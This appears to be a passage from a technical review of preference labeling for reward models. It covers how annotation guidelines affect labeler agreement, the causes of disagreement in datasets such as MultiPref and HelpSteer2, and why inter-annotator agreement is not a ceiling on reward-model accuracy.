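Developers care how well the model trained on the labels performs, so He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, compared prompts by that performance and didn't measure agreement with people. They had Llama 3.1 70B score responses under six prompts, then trained a smaller model on preferences derived from each set of scores.

| Prompt for the labeling model | Trained model's benchmark average |
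|---|---|
| One response at a time, no guidelines | 43.45 |
| Two responses, no guidelines | 41.47 |
| Two responses, general guidelines | 41.30 |
| Two responses, explanation required | 41.75 |
| Two responses, general guidelines and explanation | 41.23 |
| Two responses, fine-grained guidelines and explanation | 40.33 |

Before this training, the smaller model scored 34.03. The simplest prompt beat the most detailed by 3.1 points, and He and colleagues conclude that simple prompts work best. But 2.0 of those points came from showing one response at a time instead of two. With two responses, adding general guidelines lowered the score by only 0.2 to 0.5 points, and replacing them with fine-grained ones lowered it by another 0.9. The researchers give no margins of error for these averages, so the smaller differences could be noise from training.

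Language models also wrote the fine-grained guidelines, so the guidelines contained no new information about what people prefer. The result is therefore only weak evidence against guidelines that researchers write from experience with their own labelers.

Lee and colleagues found the opposite in a smaller test. They trained one model on labels from the short prompt and another on labels from the detailed prompt with reasoning. People preferred the second model's summaries 59 percent of the time, or 55 percent after adjusting for length. Because the prompts differed in both detail and reasoning, it's unclear which helped.

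### Agreement among models

Researchers without human labels sometimes use agreement among several models to judge whether a rubric is clear. To test this approach, Han and Kim had five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google apply existing rubrics to news summaries, medical conversations and casual dialogue. They then had one of the models, Claude Opus 5.5, rewrite the clauses on which the models disagreed most, without seeing any human labels.

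On the summaries, Krippendorff's alpha among the five models rose by 0.069, from 0.577. Rewriting randomly chosen clauses instead had almost no effect, so the procedure found the unclear parts of the rubric. But agreement with expert ratings didn't improve. Kendall's tau changed by −0.007, with a 95 percent interval from −0.037 to 0.021. On the other two datasets, neither kind of agreement clearly changed.

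A likely explanation is that Claude resolved each ambiguity in line with how other models tend to interpret it, but not with how the experts did. The models then agreed with each other because they shared an interpretation, much as human labelers can agree by following the same arbitrary rule.

Models can also agree with very little guidance. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) found that three leading models' scores for the same writing correlated at only about 0.24 when each model wrote its own rubric. Giving them the same headings, without explaining them, restored 62 percent of their total agreement. In one case, models gave more than 9 out of 10 to a pitch for a for-profit tutoring company in China. They praised its formatting and projections but overlooked that a 2021 policy had banned the business.

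Adding more models helps less than adding independent judges would, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten models. Together the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges.

How closely models agree with people also depends on what they are judging. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compares five models' and three people's judgments of the same answers to questions about culture. On answer quality, agreement between models and people was 88 percent as high as agreement among the people. On two more subjective rubrics, it was 58 and 66 percent as high.

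### Details that a model couldn't guess

Raters often know things that their written rubric leaves out. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that models came closest to human scores where the rubric described something visible in the text. They were further from human scores where those scores seemed to depend on a habit of the raters or on the group whose work they were judging, such as language learners writing essays. A model that applies the rubric literally may use a standard that the raters did not.

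Showing models how people judged similar cases can supply some of this knowledge. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a study of how AI agents handle private information, gave models people's annotations of other responses to the same scenario. Every pair of models then agreed more often, and their judgments matched the researchers' own labels more closely, although that check covered only 30 items.

Detail seems to help less when the judgment is a matter of degree. *CQA-Eval* (2025), a study of answers to medical questions, found that fine-grained instructions could bring GPT-4o closer to experts on correctness, at least on a three-point scale, but coarse instructions worked better for relevance.

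The most useful details are examples with explanations from the same task, background on how the raters worked, and the specific facts that a good answer needs. Longer definitions of general qualities help less, because a capable model already has a reasonable idea of what "helpful" or "coherent" means. Guidelines that a model expands on its own are the least dependable, because they can make a rubric more precise without making it closer to what people want.

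## Which kinds of disagreement can instructions remove?

Instructions can remove disagreement about which standard to apply. They help less when labelers share a standard but read carelessly, miss a mistake or make different guesses about what the user wanted. When labelers differ in taste or values, a rule can make their labels match, but they will still disagree about which response is better.

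The mix of these sources of disagreement varies between tasks, which probably explains much of why detailed instructions work better on some tasks than on others. In Röttger's experiment with tweets, detailed guidelines removed about three-quarters of the disagreement. In the Safe RLHF project, asking only about helpfulness removed about a fifth, and among the EuroExec experts, checklists removed about a seventh.

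The mix of disagreements also limits how much any guideline can raise agreement. Suppose two labelers disagree on 28 percent of comparisons, and a third of those disagreements come from a trade-off that the guideline leaves open. Even a perfect rule for that trade-off would raise agreement only from 72 to about 81 percent.

### Five sources of disagreement

In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten people who had worked on annotation teams. They distinguish annotators' errors, ambiguous instructions, data that lack necessary information, subjectivity, and the wrong annotators for the task. For comparisons of responses, it is more useful to distinguish carelessness, missed errors, unclear prompts, unsettled trade-offs, and differences of taste or value, because instructions affect each differently.

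Instructions do the least to reduce disagreement caused by carelessness. Suppose a user asks for a reply in French, and a tired labeler picks an English response over a French one without rereading the prompt. The labeler already knew the rule, and a longer guideline may only make the work more tiring. Feedback, retraining or dropping careless labelers is more likely to help. But managers can blame carelessness too readily. Harvey and colleagues cite research in which managers treated low agreement as error and refused to pay many annotators, although widespread disagreement more often means that the instructions or the data are unclear.

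Careful labelers can still miss an error. Suppose two responses convert 5 feet 7 inches to centimeters, and the more polished one gives 174 instead of 170. An instruction to recalculate every number would probably help, if labelers have time to follow it. It would help less with a wrong drug dose, because labelers have to know the correct dose or look it up. A checklist written for the prompt can supply the correct dose, but it is then more like an answer key than a rule.

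If the prompt is unclear, labelers may disagree about what the user meant. When a user asks "How do I get rid of a mole?", one response might discuss garden pests and the other skin growths. A guideline to favor responses that ask for clarification would not help here, because neither response asks. Adding context to the prompt may work better. *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024) added follow-up questions and answers to vague queries such as "Is coffee good for you?" and found that this could increase agreement between evaluators. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives a similar example from hate-speech labeling. Whether a reclaimed slur is hateful depends on who wrote it, which labelers may be unable to tell from the text.

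Rules are most useful when labelers weigh the same qualities differently. Suppose a user asks for the main points of a phone contract. Response A covers everything in dense prose, while Response B is easy to read but omits a cancellation fee. Two labelers can agree on these strengths and weaknesses and still choose different responses. If the guideline puts completeness about costs ahead of readability, everyone who notices the missing fee will pick A.

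Differences of taste or value remain even when labelers have read everything and agree on the facts. A rule that funny birthday poems beat tender ones would make labelers agree perfectly, but their labels would no longer show which poem people like better. The same applies to moral questions, such as whether a response should encourage someone to give up meat.

However, subjective disagreement isn't always hard to remove. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Sandri and colleagues that found subjectivity to be the main source of disagreement about offensive language. Röttger's guidelines worked very well on a similar task. People can apparently set their own opinions aside if they are given a definite enough rule.

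### What divided labelers in two large datasets

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied two datasets with several labels per comparison. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses, and each marked a tie, a slight preference or a significant one. In HelpSteer2, three to five people rated the helpfulness of both responses in each of about 12,000 pairs on a scale of 1 to 5. The researchers converted these ratings into preferences, counting a gap of 1 point as slight and a larger gap as significant.

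One study classed a pair of responses as diverging if labelers preferred different responses, unless all of them marked only ties or slight preferences. In MultiPref, 39 percent of pairs diverged, compared with 24 percent in HelpSteer2. In 11 percent of all MultiPref pairs and 15 percent of all HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one labeler significantly preferred one response and at least one significantly preferred the other.

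These figures aren't comparable with disagreement between two labelers, because a single dissenter among four can make a pair of responses count as divergent. If two labelers agreed 73 percent of the time and every pair of responses were equally contested, about half the pairs would have at least one dissenter among four labelers.

To identify why labelers disagreed, the researchers examined 100 random diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up ten causes in four classes. Three of them then labeled 50 more pairs from each dataset, marking every cause that applied, and they often disagreed. Kappa for choosing exactly the same set of causes was 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. With partial credit for overlapping sets, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.68 and 0.62.

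The table shows how often each cause occurs among diverging pairs. The columns add up to about 160 percent because many pairs have more than one cause. The last column is an estimate of what a rule could do and does not come from the study.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | What a rule could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Unclear request | 20% | 22% | Set a default for common cases |
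| Style | Length | 38% | 44% | Settle many cases |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% | Settle most cases |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% | Only impose one taste |
| Style | Technical level | 10% | 10% | Settle cases where the reader is known |
| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% | Settle most cases through a policy |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% | Settle some cases |
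| Refusals | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% | Settle most cases through a policy |
| Refusals | Two different refusals | 20% | 0% | Settle many cases through a policy |
| Errors | Mistakes in a response | 14% | 24% | Tell labelers what to check |

Length is the most common cause of disagreement and one of the easiest to write rules for. In one pair, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the responses were 356 and 53 words long. A rule to prefer the shorter response when both answer the question would settle this case. But labelers would still have to judge how much detail a medical question needs, and pairs that differ in length often differ in other ways too.

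Disagreements about other kinds of style are harder to remove. A guideline to assume a reader without a physics degree would help labelers compare two explanations of Schrödinger's cat, but a guideline can't establish which of two bean recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" is the better poem.

Rules work well for refusals because a company can decide what its model should refuse. When a user asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, one response described some and the other rejected the idea. With a clear policy, every labeler would know which response to choose, even if they disagreed with the policy. How much such a policy would raise agreement depends heavily on the prompts. MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, while the HelpSteer2 sample contained no disagreements about safety.

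A guideline can cover only the common types of unclear requests. One user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server". One response described itself as a PostgreSQL database server, and the other displayed a command prompt. A rule that responses to role-play requests should act out the role would favor the second, but many vague requests don't follow a recognizable pattern.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than annotator error. They can't fully establish this from their categories, because the "errors" class covers mistakes in the responses and no category covers careless labeling. If a labeler clicks at random and one response is much longer, any resulting disagreement looks like one about length.

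### Different criteria and different thresholds

Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, relabeled part of Anthropic's data and looked at how annotators reached their choices. They attributed disagreement to different thresholds in 37 percent of low-agreement pairs, different criteria in 29 percent, subjective requests in 28 percent and clear mistakes in the original labels in only 2 percent. The last figure is weak evidence that mistakes are rare, because annotators can easily agree that a clear mistake is wrong, so few mistakes would appear among these pairs.

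Annotators can also disagree about thresholds, meaning they use the same criterion but differ on how well a response must meet it. In one example, a user who has just moved to a new city asks how to meet people. One response offers to connect the user with a service, and the other summarizes research on friendship. A strict annotator marks both as bad because neither is much help, while a lenient one slightly prefers the first. Examples of responses that just pass and just fail would probably reduce this disagreement, though new cases would still fall between them.

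Yeh and colleagues recommend offering a "both are bad" option. Without one, an annotator who sees two responses that both help a burglar has to pick one arbitrarily. With one, annotators can disagree about how bad the responses must be to choose it.

### Do people disagree about the same responses twice?

If disagreement came mainly from stable tastes, two people who disagreed about a pair of responses should usually disagree about it again. A workshop paper, *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), provides a partial test. Thirty-three graduate students judged 720 pairs from Anthropic's data, with two students per pair. Each student did the task in two formats at different times. In one, they scored each response from 1 to 5. In the other, they chose the better response, or neither, and marked how large the difference was. The researchers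 deliberately left "quality" undefined.

The format made little difference to overall agreement. Two students made the same choice 59 percent of the time when they compared responses directly, and 54 percent when the researchers derived the choices from the students' scores. Kappa was 0.40 for direct comparisons and 0.38 for choices derived from scores.

The students' strong disagreements, however, mostly fell on different items in the two formats. The overlap was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with roughly 0.11 for two unrelated sets of that size. When the same student judged a pair in both formats, the two choices matched 60 percent of the time, hardly more often than two different students agreed in direct comparisons.

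Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends more on the design of the task than on the individual items. Their evidence is limited because no student repeated a task in the same format, so some of the change between formats could be ordinary inconsistency. The two formats also measured different kinds of disagreement. A strict student and a lenient one might give the same response a 1 and a 4 but still agree on which of two responses is better.

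Either explanation weakens the case for attributing most of the disagreement to stable individual preferences, and suggests that instructions could reduce more of it. When "quality" is undefined, a student could put accuracy first one day and tone first another. A priority order might prevent that.

The study also tested language models with up to 8 billion parameters as labelers. The items they disagreed on overlapped by less than 0.07 with the items people disagreed on. Disagreement among such models is therefore a poor way to find the passages of a guideline that people will find unclear.

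Liu and colleagues propose having labelers repeat some comparisons in the same format, which could help separate stable taste from inconsistency. Such retests are rare. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in a major archive of language-technology research reported one.

### Why adding rules can create conflicts

A list of rules leaves labelers to decide for themselves when the rules favor different responses. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, call this freedom discretion and compare it with a judge's. To measure it, they took 21 principles, such as "The AI should be as helpful to the user as possible." They applied these to the harmlessness part of Anthropic's data and to a safety dataset from Peking University. For each pair and each principle, GPT-4o judged which response fit the principle better, or whether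 neither clearly did. The researchers then sorted the pairs into three groups:

- consensus: at least one principle favors a response, and none favors the other
- conflict: at least two principles favor different responses
- indifference: no principle favors either response

The principles conflicted on about 15 to 20 percent of pairs. In one pair, a user asks how to convince a friend that atheism is right. GPT-4o judged the response that asks how the user wants to persuade the friend to be more helpful and obedient. It judged the other response, which asks whether the user understands how belief in God could be good for the friend, to be more balanced and less likely to cause harm. The principles alone don't determine which response a labeler should choose.

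The researchers used the existing human labels to see which principles people usually favored in such conflicts. In Anthropic's data, no principle matched the labels in every conflict. The labels most often matched the principles against conspiracy theories, racism and sexism, and cruelty, and least often matched those in favor of helpfulness, obedience and free speech.

People also chose against the principles in 28.9 percent of the pairs with a consensus in Anthropic's data and 14.4 percent in the Peking data. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, but that is too strong. The researchers selected the principles themselves, so the labelers weren't trying to follow them. There can also be a "consensus" when only one of the 21 principles is relevant. And GPT-4o may have misjudged some pairs, since the researchers acknowledge that applying even one principle can require discretion.

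Under these definitions, a new rule can turn indifference into consensus or consensus into conflict, but it cannot turn conflict back into consensus, because the rules that already favored different responses still do. To see the cumulative effect, suppose each rule applies to a tenth of comparisons and is equally likely to favor either response, independently of the other rules.

| Number of rules | No rule applies | All applicable rules agree | Rules conflict |
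|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| 5 | 59% | 37% | 4% |
| 13 | 25% | 52% | 23% |
| 21 | 11% | 46% | 43% |
| 40 | 1% | 23% | 76% |

In this model, 13 rules settle the largest share of comparisons, and adding more lowers that share. Real rules overlap. For example, a response that endorses cruelty usually also breaks a rule against harm. This overlap is probably why the 21 principles conflicted much less often than the model predicts. Narrower rules also conflict less, but they leave more comparisons that no rule covers.

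A strict ranking of the rules would settle every conflict between them, because labelers would follow the highest rule that favors one response. But it can lead to a poor choice when one response is slightly worse on the top rule and far better on everything else. Exceptions like those in InstructGPT's guideline probably improve the choices, but they replace disagreement about priorities with disagreement about what counts as "much" more helpful and "slightly" less truthful.

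### When more than one response is acceptable

Sometimes there is no single right choice for a rule to identify. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, studied this with 20 participants in Malaysia and 107 prompts on topics such as religion, language and work. For each prompt, three participants judged whether each of three responses was acceptable, rather than comparing them, and could accept as many as they liked. In 70 percent of cases, a participant accepted more than one response to a prompt. For 79 percent of prompts, at least two responses were each acceptable to a majority.

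Chua and colleagues take the 79 percent as evidence of shared support that disappears when researchers keep only the most popular response. The figure is weaker evidence than it seems because participants accepted 65 percent of all responses. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80 percent of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. The 70 percent figure doesn't depend on participants agreeing with each other, but they may have accepted more responses because the instructions said there was no single correct answer. They may also have preferred one of the responses they accepted.

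Even so, the study shows how forced choices can exaggerate disagreement. Two labelers who find both responses acceptable may pick different ones, which will then count as a disagreement.

One of the paper's examples is the year of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia in 1963. If one response gives 1957 and the other 1963, a guideline could require labelers to prefer 1957, and nearly all of them would then agree. A labeler from Sabah who considers 1963 the better answer would still think so, but could not record it unless the form also let labelers mark both answers as acceptable.

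## How accurate can a reward model be when labelers disagree?

Disagreement that remains despite instructions limits how accurate a reward model can be, but the limit is usually higher than the rate at which labelers agree with each other. If two labelers agree on 73 percent of comparisons, the best possible reward model would match a new labeler's choice between 73 and 84 percent of the time. It could match the majority choice of several labelers even more often.

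Reward-model accuracy is the share of comparisons left out of training in which the model scores the labeler's choice higher. Developers use it to choose between reward models and to decide whether to buy more labels. A developer who thinks 73 percent is the highest accuracy possible may stop work on a model that has reached 72 percent, even if it could improve by another ten points.

### The claim that agreement is a ceiling

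The main hypothesis of Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović (2016), in *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*, was that agreement between annotators approximates an upper bound on a classifier's performance. The classifier came close to the annotators' agreement on three of their datasets, and a gap remained on three others. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, found the same claim in journal articles, university lecture slides and posts by well-known researchers. The claim had persisted even though an earlier review had listed 20 systems that did better than their annotators' agreement.

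In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 16 experts, all with at least a master's degree, judge 5,651 pairs of long research reports written by AI agents. Three experts judged each pair, considering factors such as usefulness, coherence and completeness. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4 percent of the time.

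The researchers then trained a model to write a rubric for each research question. A second model scored both reports against the rubric, so the two models together worked as a reward model. They picked the report that experts preferred in 65.68 percent of test pairs. The figure was 60.8 percent with rubrics written by GPT-5, and 48.8 percent, no better than chance, with a general rubric that people had written for all questions.

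Lv and colleagues call the 71.4 percent a "practical upper bound" for any model trained on these labels. They conclude that ambiguous pairs, rather than the model's limitations, cause most of the remaining errors. If they are right, their model is within 6 points of the best possible score. But the true limit could be up to 20 points higher than they assume.

### Deriving the limit

A reward model can agree with labelers more often than they agree with each other, because labelers' choices vary, while the model always scores the same response the same way. Suppose 80 percent of people would choose response A. Two randomly chosen people would agree 68 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), but a model that always picks A would agree with a randomly chosen person 80 percent of the time.

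In general, let m be the share of labelers who would choose the more popular response to a given prompt. Assume that all labelers come from one population and choose independently. The probability that two of them agree is:

a = m² + (1 − m)²

A model can't do better than to pick the more popular response every time, which matches a new labeler with probability m. Solving the equation for m gives:

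m = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

This is the limit if every pair of responses is equally contested. If some pairs are more contested than others, the limit for the whole dataset is the average of m, which is lower than the value the formula gives for the average agreement rate. The limit can't fall below the average agreement rate, because m is at least as large as a for every pair.

| Agreement between two labelers | Lowest possible limit | Highest possible limit |
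|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 72% |
| 63% | 63% | 75% |
| 73% | 73% | 84% |
| 77% | 77% | 87% |

If both options are equally common, the highest kappa a reward model can reach with a single labeler is between the labelers' kappa with each other and the square root of that kappa. If the labelers' kappa is 0.46, the model's maximum is between 0.46 and 0.68.

The table applies only to agreement between labelers from the same population. Anthropic's 63 percent is agreement between researchers and crowdworkers, so it doesn't limit a reward model's accuracy in the same way. In principle, the crowdworkers could all have agreed with one another while the researchers were divided, and a reward model could then have predicted the crowdworkers' choices perfectly.

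The limit also assumes that the model's input doesn't identify the labeler. If one labeler always preferred short answers, a model given each labeler's identity could learn this and predict that labeler's choices with accuracy above the limit set by m.

### A simulation

Richie and colleagues tested the ceiling claim on simulated annotators, whose behavior they could control. In the simplest version, two annotators sorted items into two classes. Each item had one numerical feature, and the higher its value, the more likely an annotator was to choose the first class. Each annotator labeled half of the 1,000 training items, and both labeled the same 100 test items. The researchers then fit a standard statistical model to the training labels.

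Over 100 runs, the annotators' average kappa with each other was 0.16, while the model's average kappa with an annotator was 0.35. The model's maximum under the square-root rule is 0.40, so it came fairly close even though its training labels were very noisy.

Richie and colleagues then made the simulation harder by giving the annotators different thresholds, making them more consistent, hiding from the model a second feature that the annotators used, and adding randomness to the model's choices. The model still beat the annotators' agreement in 46 of 54 combinations. Among the 27 combinations in which the model's choices weren't random, it fell short in only one, where very consistent annotators with identical thresholds relied heavily on the hidden feature.

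The exception helps explain why the claim seemed true for so long. Older language-processing systems missed much of what annotators noticed, so they usually scored below the annotators' agreement. Agreement and accuracy also tend to rise together, which can make agreement look like a limit on accuracy. Richie and colleagues add that the claim is convenient because it makes a model's score look closer to perfect.

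### Clear choices and coin flips

The low end of each range in the table is correct only in an extreme case, where labelers are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on all the others. A perfect model would then match a labeler's choice on every unanimous pair and half of the split pairs, and two labelers would agree with each other equally often. With 73 percent agreement, 46 percent of pairs would have to be unanimous and 54 percent evenly split.

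The limit reaches the high end only if every pair is equally contested, with about 84 percent of labelers preferring the same response. Real datasets fall somewhere between the low and high ends. If every split from 50–50 to 100–0 were equally common, two labelers would agree 67 percent of the time and the limit would be 75 percent, about two-thirds of the way from the lowest to the highest value possible at that agreement rate.

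Two labels per pair give only the agreement rate, so they can't show where in the range a dataset falls. A third label doesn't help, because if two experts agree 71.4 percent of the time, three will be unanimous on 57.1 percent of pairs however the disagreement is spread. Lv and colleagues report 57.8 percent, which is close to this figure but doesn't help determine the limit.

With four labels per pair, the two extremes begin to look different:

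| How four labelers would split at 71.4% agreement | Some pairs clear, the rest coin flips | All pairs equally contested |
|---|---|---|
| 4–0 | 50% | 47% |
| 3–1 | 29% | 41% |
| 2–2 | 21% | 12% |
| Limit on accuracy against one label | 71% | 83% |

A few hundred pairs with four labels each would be enough to tell these extremes apart, but finding the exact limit would take more labels per pair.

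*TripScore* (2025), a study of AI travel planning, makes a similar conversion for judgments with three possible answers. It assumes that every item has a true answer and that annotators are equally likely to miss it on every item. Two annotators agreed 71.7 percent of the time, and the paper estimates from this that a typical annotator finds the true answer 83.9 percent of the time. It also estimates that the model, which matched a person's label 60.3 percent of the time, found the true answer 68.9 percent of the time.

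As a check, the study predicts how often three annotators should all agree, and the prediction closely matches the observed 59.0 percent. But a mix of clear items and items where annotators choose at random can produce the same figure, depending on whether they choose between two answers or all three. The check therefore doesn't show that the items were equally difficult.

### What real reward models have reached

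Ouyang and colleagues tested how well InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of labelers outside the training data. They split their labelers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, rotating the groups and repeating the training with three random seeds. The reward models correctly predicted 72.4 ± 0.4 percent of the choices made by labelers in their training groups and 69.6 ± 0.9 percent of those made by the group left out.

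The labelers agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5 percent of the time. At that agreement rate, the highest accuracy a reward model can reach is between 72.6 and 84 percent, depending on how the disagreement is spread across pairs, so these models may still have had room to improve on their 72.4 percent. If labelers agreed on some pairs and split evenly on the rest, the models got almost every clear pair right. If all pairs were equally contested, the models picked the more popular response on only about 83 percent of them, and better models could have gained up to 12 points of accuracy.

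The 3-point drop on the held-out group is a sign that the groups' preferences differed slightly. The project had about 40 labelers, so each group was probably small enough for a few people's habits to matter. A reward model can learn some of the taste shared by the people who trained it, which won't fully match another group's.

The appendix to Stiennon and colleagues' paper allows a more direct comparison. It gives agreement between labelers, researchers, two reward models and a majority of at least three labelers on pairs of summaries from one small model. The margins are one standard error.

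| Who chose | Agreement with one labeler | Agreement with a majority of labelers | Agreement with a researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| A labeler | 68.6 ± 1.7% | 74.4 ± 2.0% | 77.7 ± 2.1% |
| Smaller reward model | 65.8 ± 2.0% | 71.0 ± 3.9% | 72.2 ± 4.5% |
| Larger reward model | 70.8 ± 1.8% | 72.5 ± 3.8% | 78.0 ± 3.9% |

The larger reward model agreed with labelers slightly more often than labelers agreed with each other. The margins of error are too wide to be sure the difference is real, but even with 2020 technology, the model had at least reached the supposed ceiling of labeler agreement. It also agreed with the researchers as often as a labeler did.

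The first row also helps estimate the true limit, because comparing one labeler with the majority vote of three others takes four labels. As with HREF's agreement rate, if the pairs were a mix of clear choices and coin flips, agreement with the majority would stay at 68.6 percent. If all pairs were equally contested, it would rise to about 74 percent with three voters, and somewhat higher with more. The observed 74.4 percent suggests the limit was well above 68.6 percent and perhaps close to the highest possible value of 80 percent. But these pairs all came from the same model, and a dataset with a wider range of responses would probably contain more clear choices.

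### Testing against majority labels

Part of a reward model's measured error comes from the test labels. If 84 percent of people prefer response A, then 16 percent of single labels will be for B, and a model that picks A will be marked wrong on them. A majority of several labelers favors B less often. If two labelers agree 73 percent of the time and opinion is equally split on every pair of responses, in the sense that each pair has the same level of disagreement, a perfect model would score 84 percent against single labels, 93 percent against majorities of three and 97 percent against majorities of five. Majority labels don't help when people are evenly divided, because the majority is then still a matter of chance.

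Stiennon and colleagues measured the benefit of majority voting by comparing labels with the researchers' own choices. On the training comparisons that enough people had judged, a single labeler agreed with a researcher 72 percent of the time, and the majority of three labelers agreed 77 percent of the time. If researchers and labelers belonged to one population, a majority of three could have reached at most about 78 percent, given the 72 percent for single labelers. The gain is therefore further evidence that many pairs were moderately contested instead of evenly split.

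In the research-report study, Lv and colleagues also used majority labels. They tested their model against the majority of three experts but took the ceiling from agreement between two individuals, which is another reason the ceiling is too low. The limit for their test is between 71 and 92 percent. It would be as low as 71 percent only if all experts would agree on 43 percent of the pairs. That seems unlikely, because the researchers kept only the two best reports for each question to avoid pairs with an obvious winner.

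A fairer benchmark for their model is how often one expert would match the majority of three others, which is between 71 and 78 percent by the same calculation. The model's 65.68 percent accuracy was measured on roughly 565 test pairs, so its margin of error is about 4 points either way at 95 percent confidence. Even with that margin, the model was probably less accurate than a single expert, and many of its errors may have been on pairs where most experts would have agreed.

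A model can also look better than it is when its agreement with the average human score is compared with the agreement between two people. In *SciFigQual-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on the quality of scientific figures, two people gave scores within one point of each other 71.5 percent of the time, while the best model was within one point of the average human score 93.4 percent of the time. *SciFigQual-Bench* warns that these are different quantities.

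*A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) compares a model's grades with both individual and majority grades on 168 images graded by four people. Two people gave the same grade 57.6 percent of the time, while the model matched the majority 67.9 percent of the time. The model's weighted kappa with individuals ranged from 0.532 to 0.581, compared with an average of 0.531 between two people. Most of the model's apparent lead therefore came from using majority labels, but on this task it agreed with individuals at least as well as they agreed with each other.

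*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024), which tested language models on 20 evaluation tasks, estimates a ceiling for model performance by comparing single annotators with the combined label of all annotators. This method scores people and models against the same labels, but it measures how well one person predicts the group. A model that has learned what most people choose can do better than a single annotator, and according to the paper, models may exceed its estimates.

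The meaning of a majority label depends on whether the comparison has a correct answer. In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) assume that a correct answer exists but can't be observed. They prove that the annotators' average accuracy is at most the square root of their agreement rate, as long as one annotator being right doesn't make another less likely to be right. For 73 percent agreement, the upper limit is 85 percent. The formula for equally contested pairs gives 84 percent, slightly lower because it also counts cases in which two people agree on the wrong answer.

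Xu and colleagues also prove that a model's accuracy against combined labels is a lower bound on its true accuracy. This holds only if, when the combined label is wrong, the model is at least as likely to be right as to make the same mistake. A reward model that has learned an error its labelers share, such as favoring confident but false answers, can break this condition, and its measured accuracy can then exceed its true accuracy.

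### Noise in the training labels

Noise in the test labels lowers even a perfect model's score. Noise in the training labels makes it harder to train a good model, but much of it can average out over many comparisons. Suppose 84 percent of labelers would choose response A, and someone then flips 30 percent of all labels at random. About 64 percent of the labels still favor A (0.84 × 0.7 + 0.16 × 0.3), so a model trained on enough similar examples can still learn to score A higher. But the lead over 50 percent shrinks from 34 points to 14, so reaching the same confidence takes at least six times as many labels.

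Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, tested this on four public datasets, using four base models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters. The table shows how much of its best accuracy each reward model kept after the researchers flipped 30 percent of the training labels.

| Base model | Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | UltraFeedback | LMSYS Arena | PKU-SafeRLHF |
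|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million parameters | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% |

Shen and colleagues conclude that reward model performance isn't affected until 30 to 40 percent of labels are flipped. This overstates how well the models tolerate flipped labels, because random guessing is already right half the time. If a model's best accuracy is 70 percent, random guessing would retain 71 percent of that accuracy. A model that retained 95 percent would score 66.5 percent and lose about a sixth of its advantage over chance, while one that retained 78.9 percent would score about 55 percent and lose about three-quarters of that advantage.

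Even so, most of the models held up well given this much noise. The flips added to whatever disagreement the labels already contained. If 84 percent of labelers originally favored one response in each pair, two labels for the same pair would agree only about 54 percent of the time after the flips, less often than in any of the published campaigns. Ordinary disagreement between labelers should therefore harm the models less than the flips did.

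As more labels were flipped, the reward models' predicted probabilities also moved toward 50 percent, as they should when labels are noisier. In the Bradley–Terry formula, an 84 percent preference corresponds to a score gap of about 1.7, and a 64 percent preference to a gap of about 0.6. A reward model trained on noisy labels may therefore rank two responses correctly but give the better one a much smaller advantage. Accuracy doesn't measure the size of this gap, which affects how strongly the language model's training favors the better response.

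Random flips are only a rough imitation of human disagreement, which is concentrated on close pairs. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used more realistic noise. A 70-billion-parameter reward model stood in for people and scored pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts. In the noiseless version, the higher-scoring response always won. In the noisy version, the researchers drew the winner at random with the probability given by the Bradley–Terry formula, so close pairs were often reversed and lopsided ones rarely. Of the 300,000 noisy labels, 33.6 percent differed from the noiseless ones.

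Two independent sets of such labels would agree on 55 to 66 percent of pairs, so this noise is comparable to the disagreement in the less consistent human labeling campaigns. The researchers trained smaller reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons and used them to pick the best of many responses to new prompts. They then used the large model to measure the actual quality of the picks.

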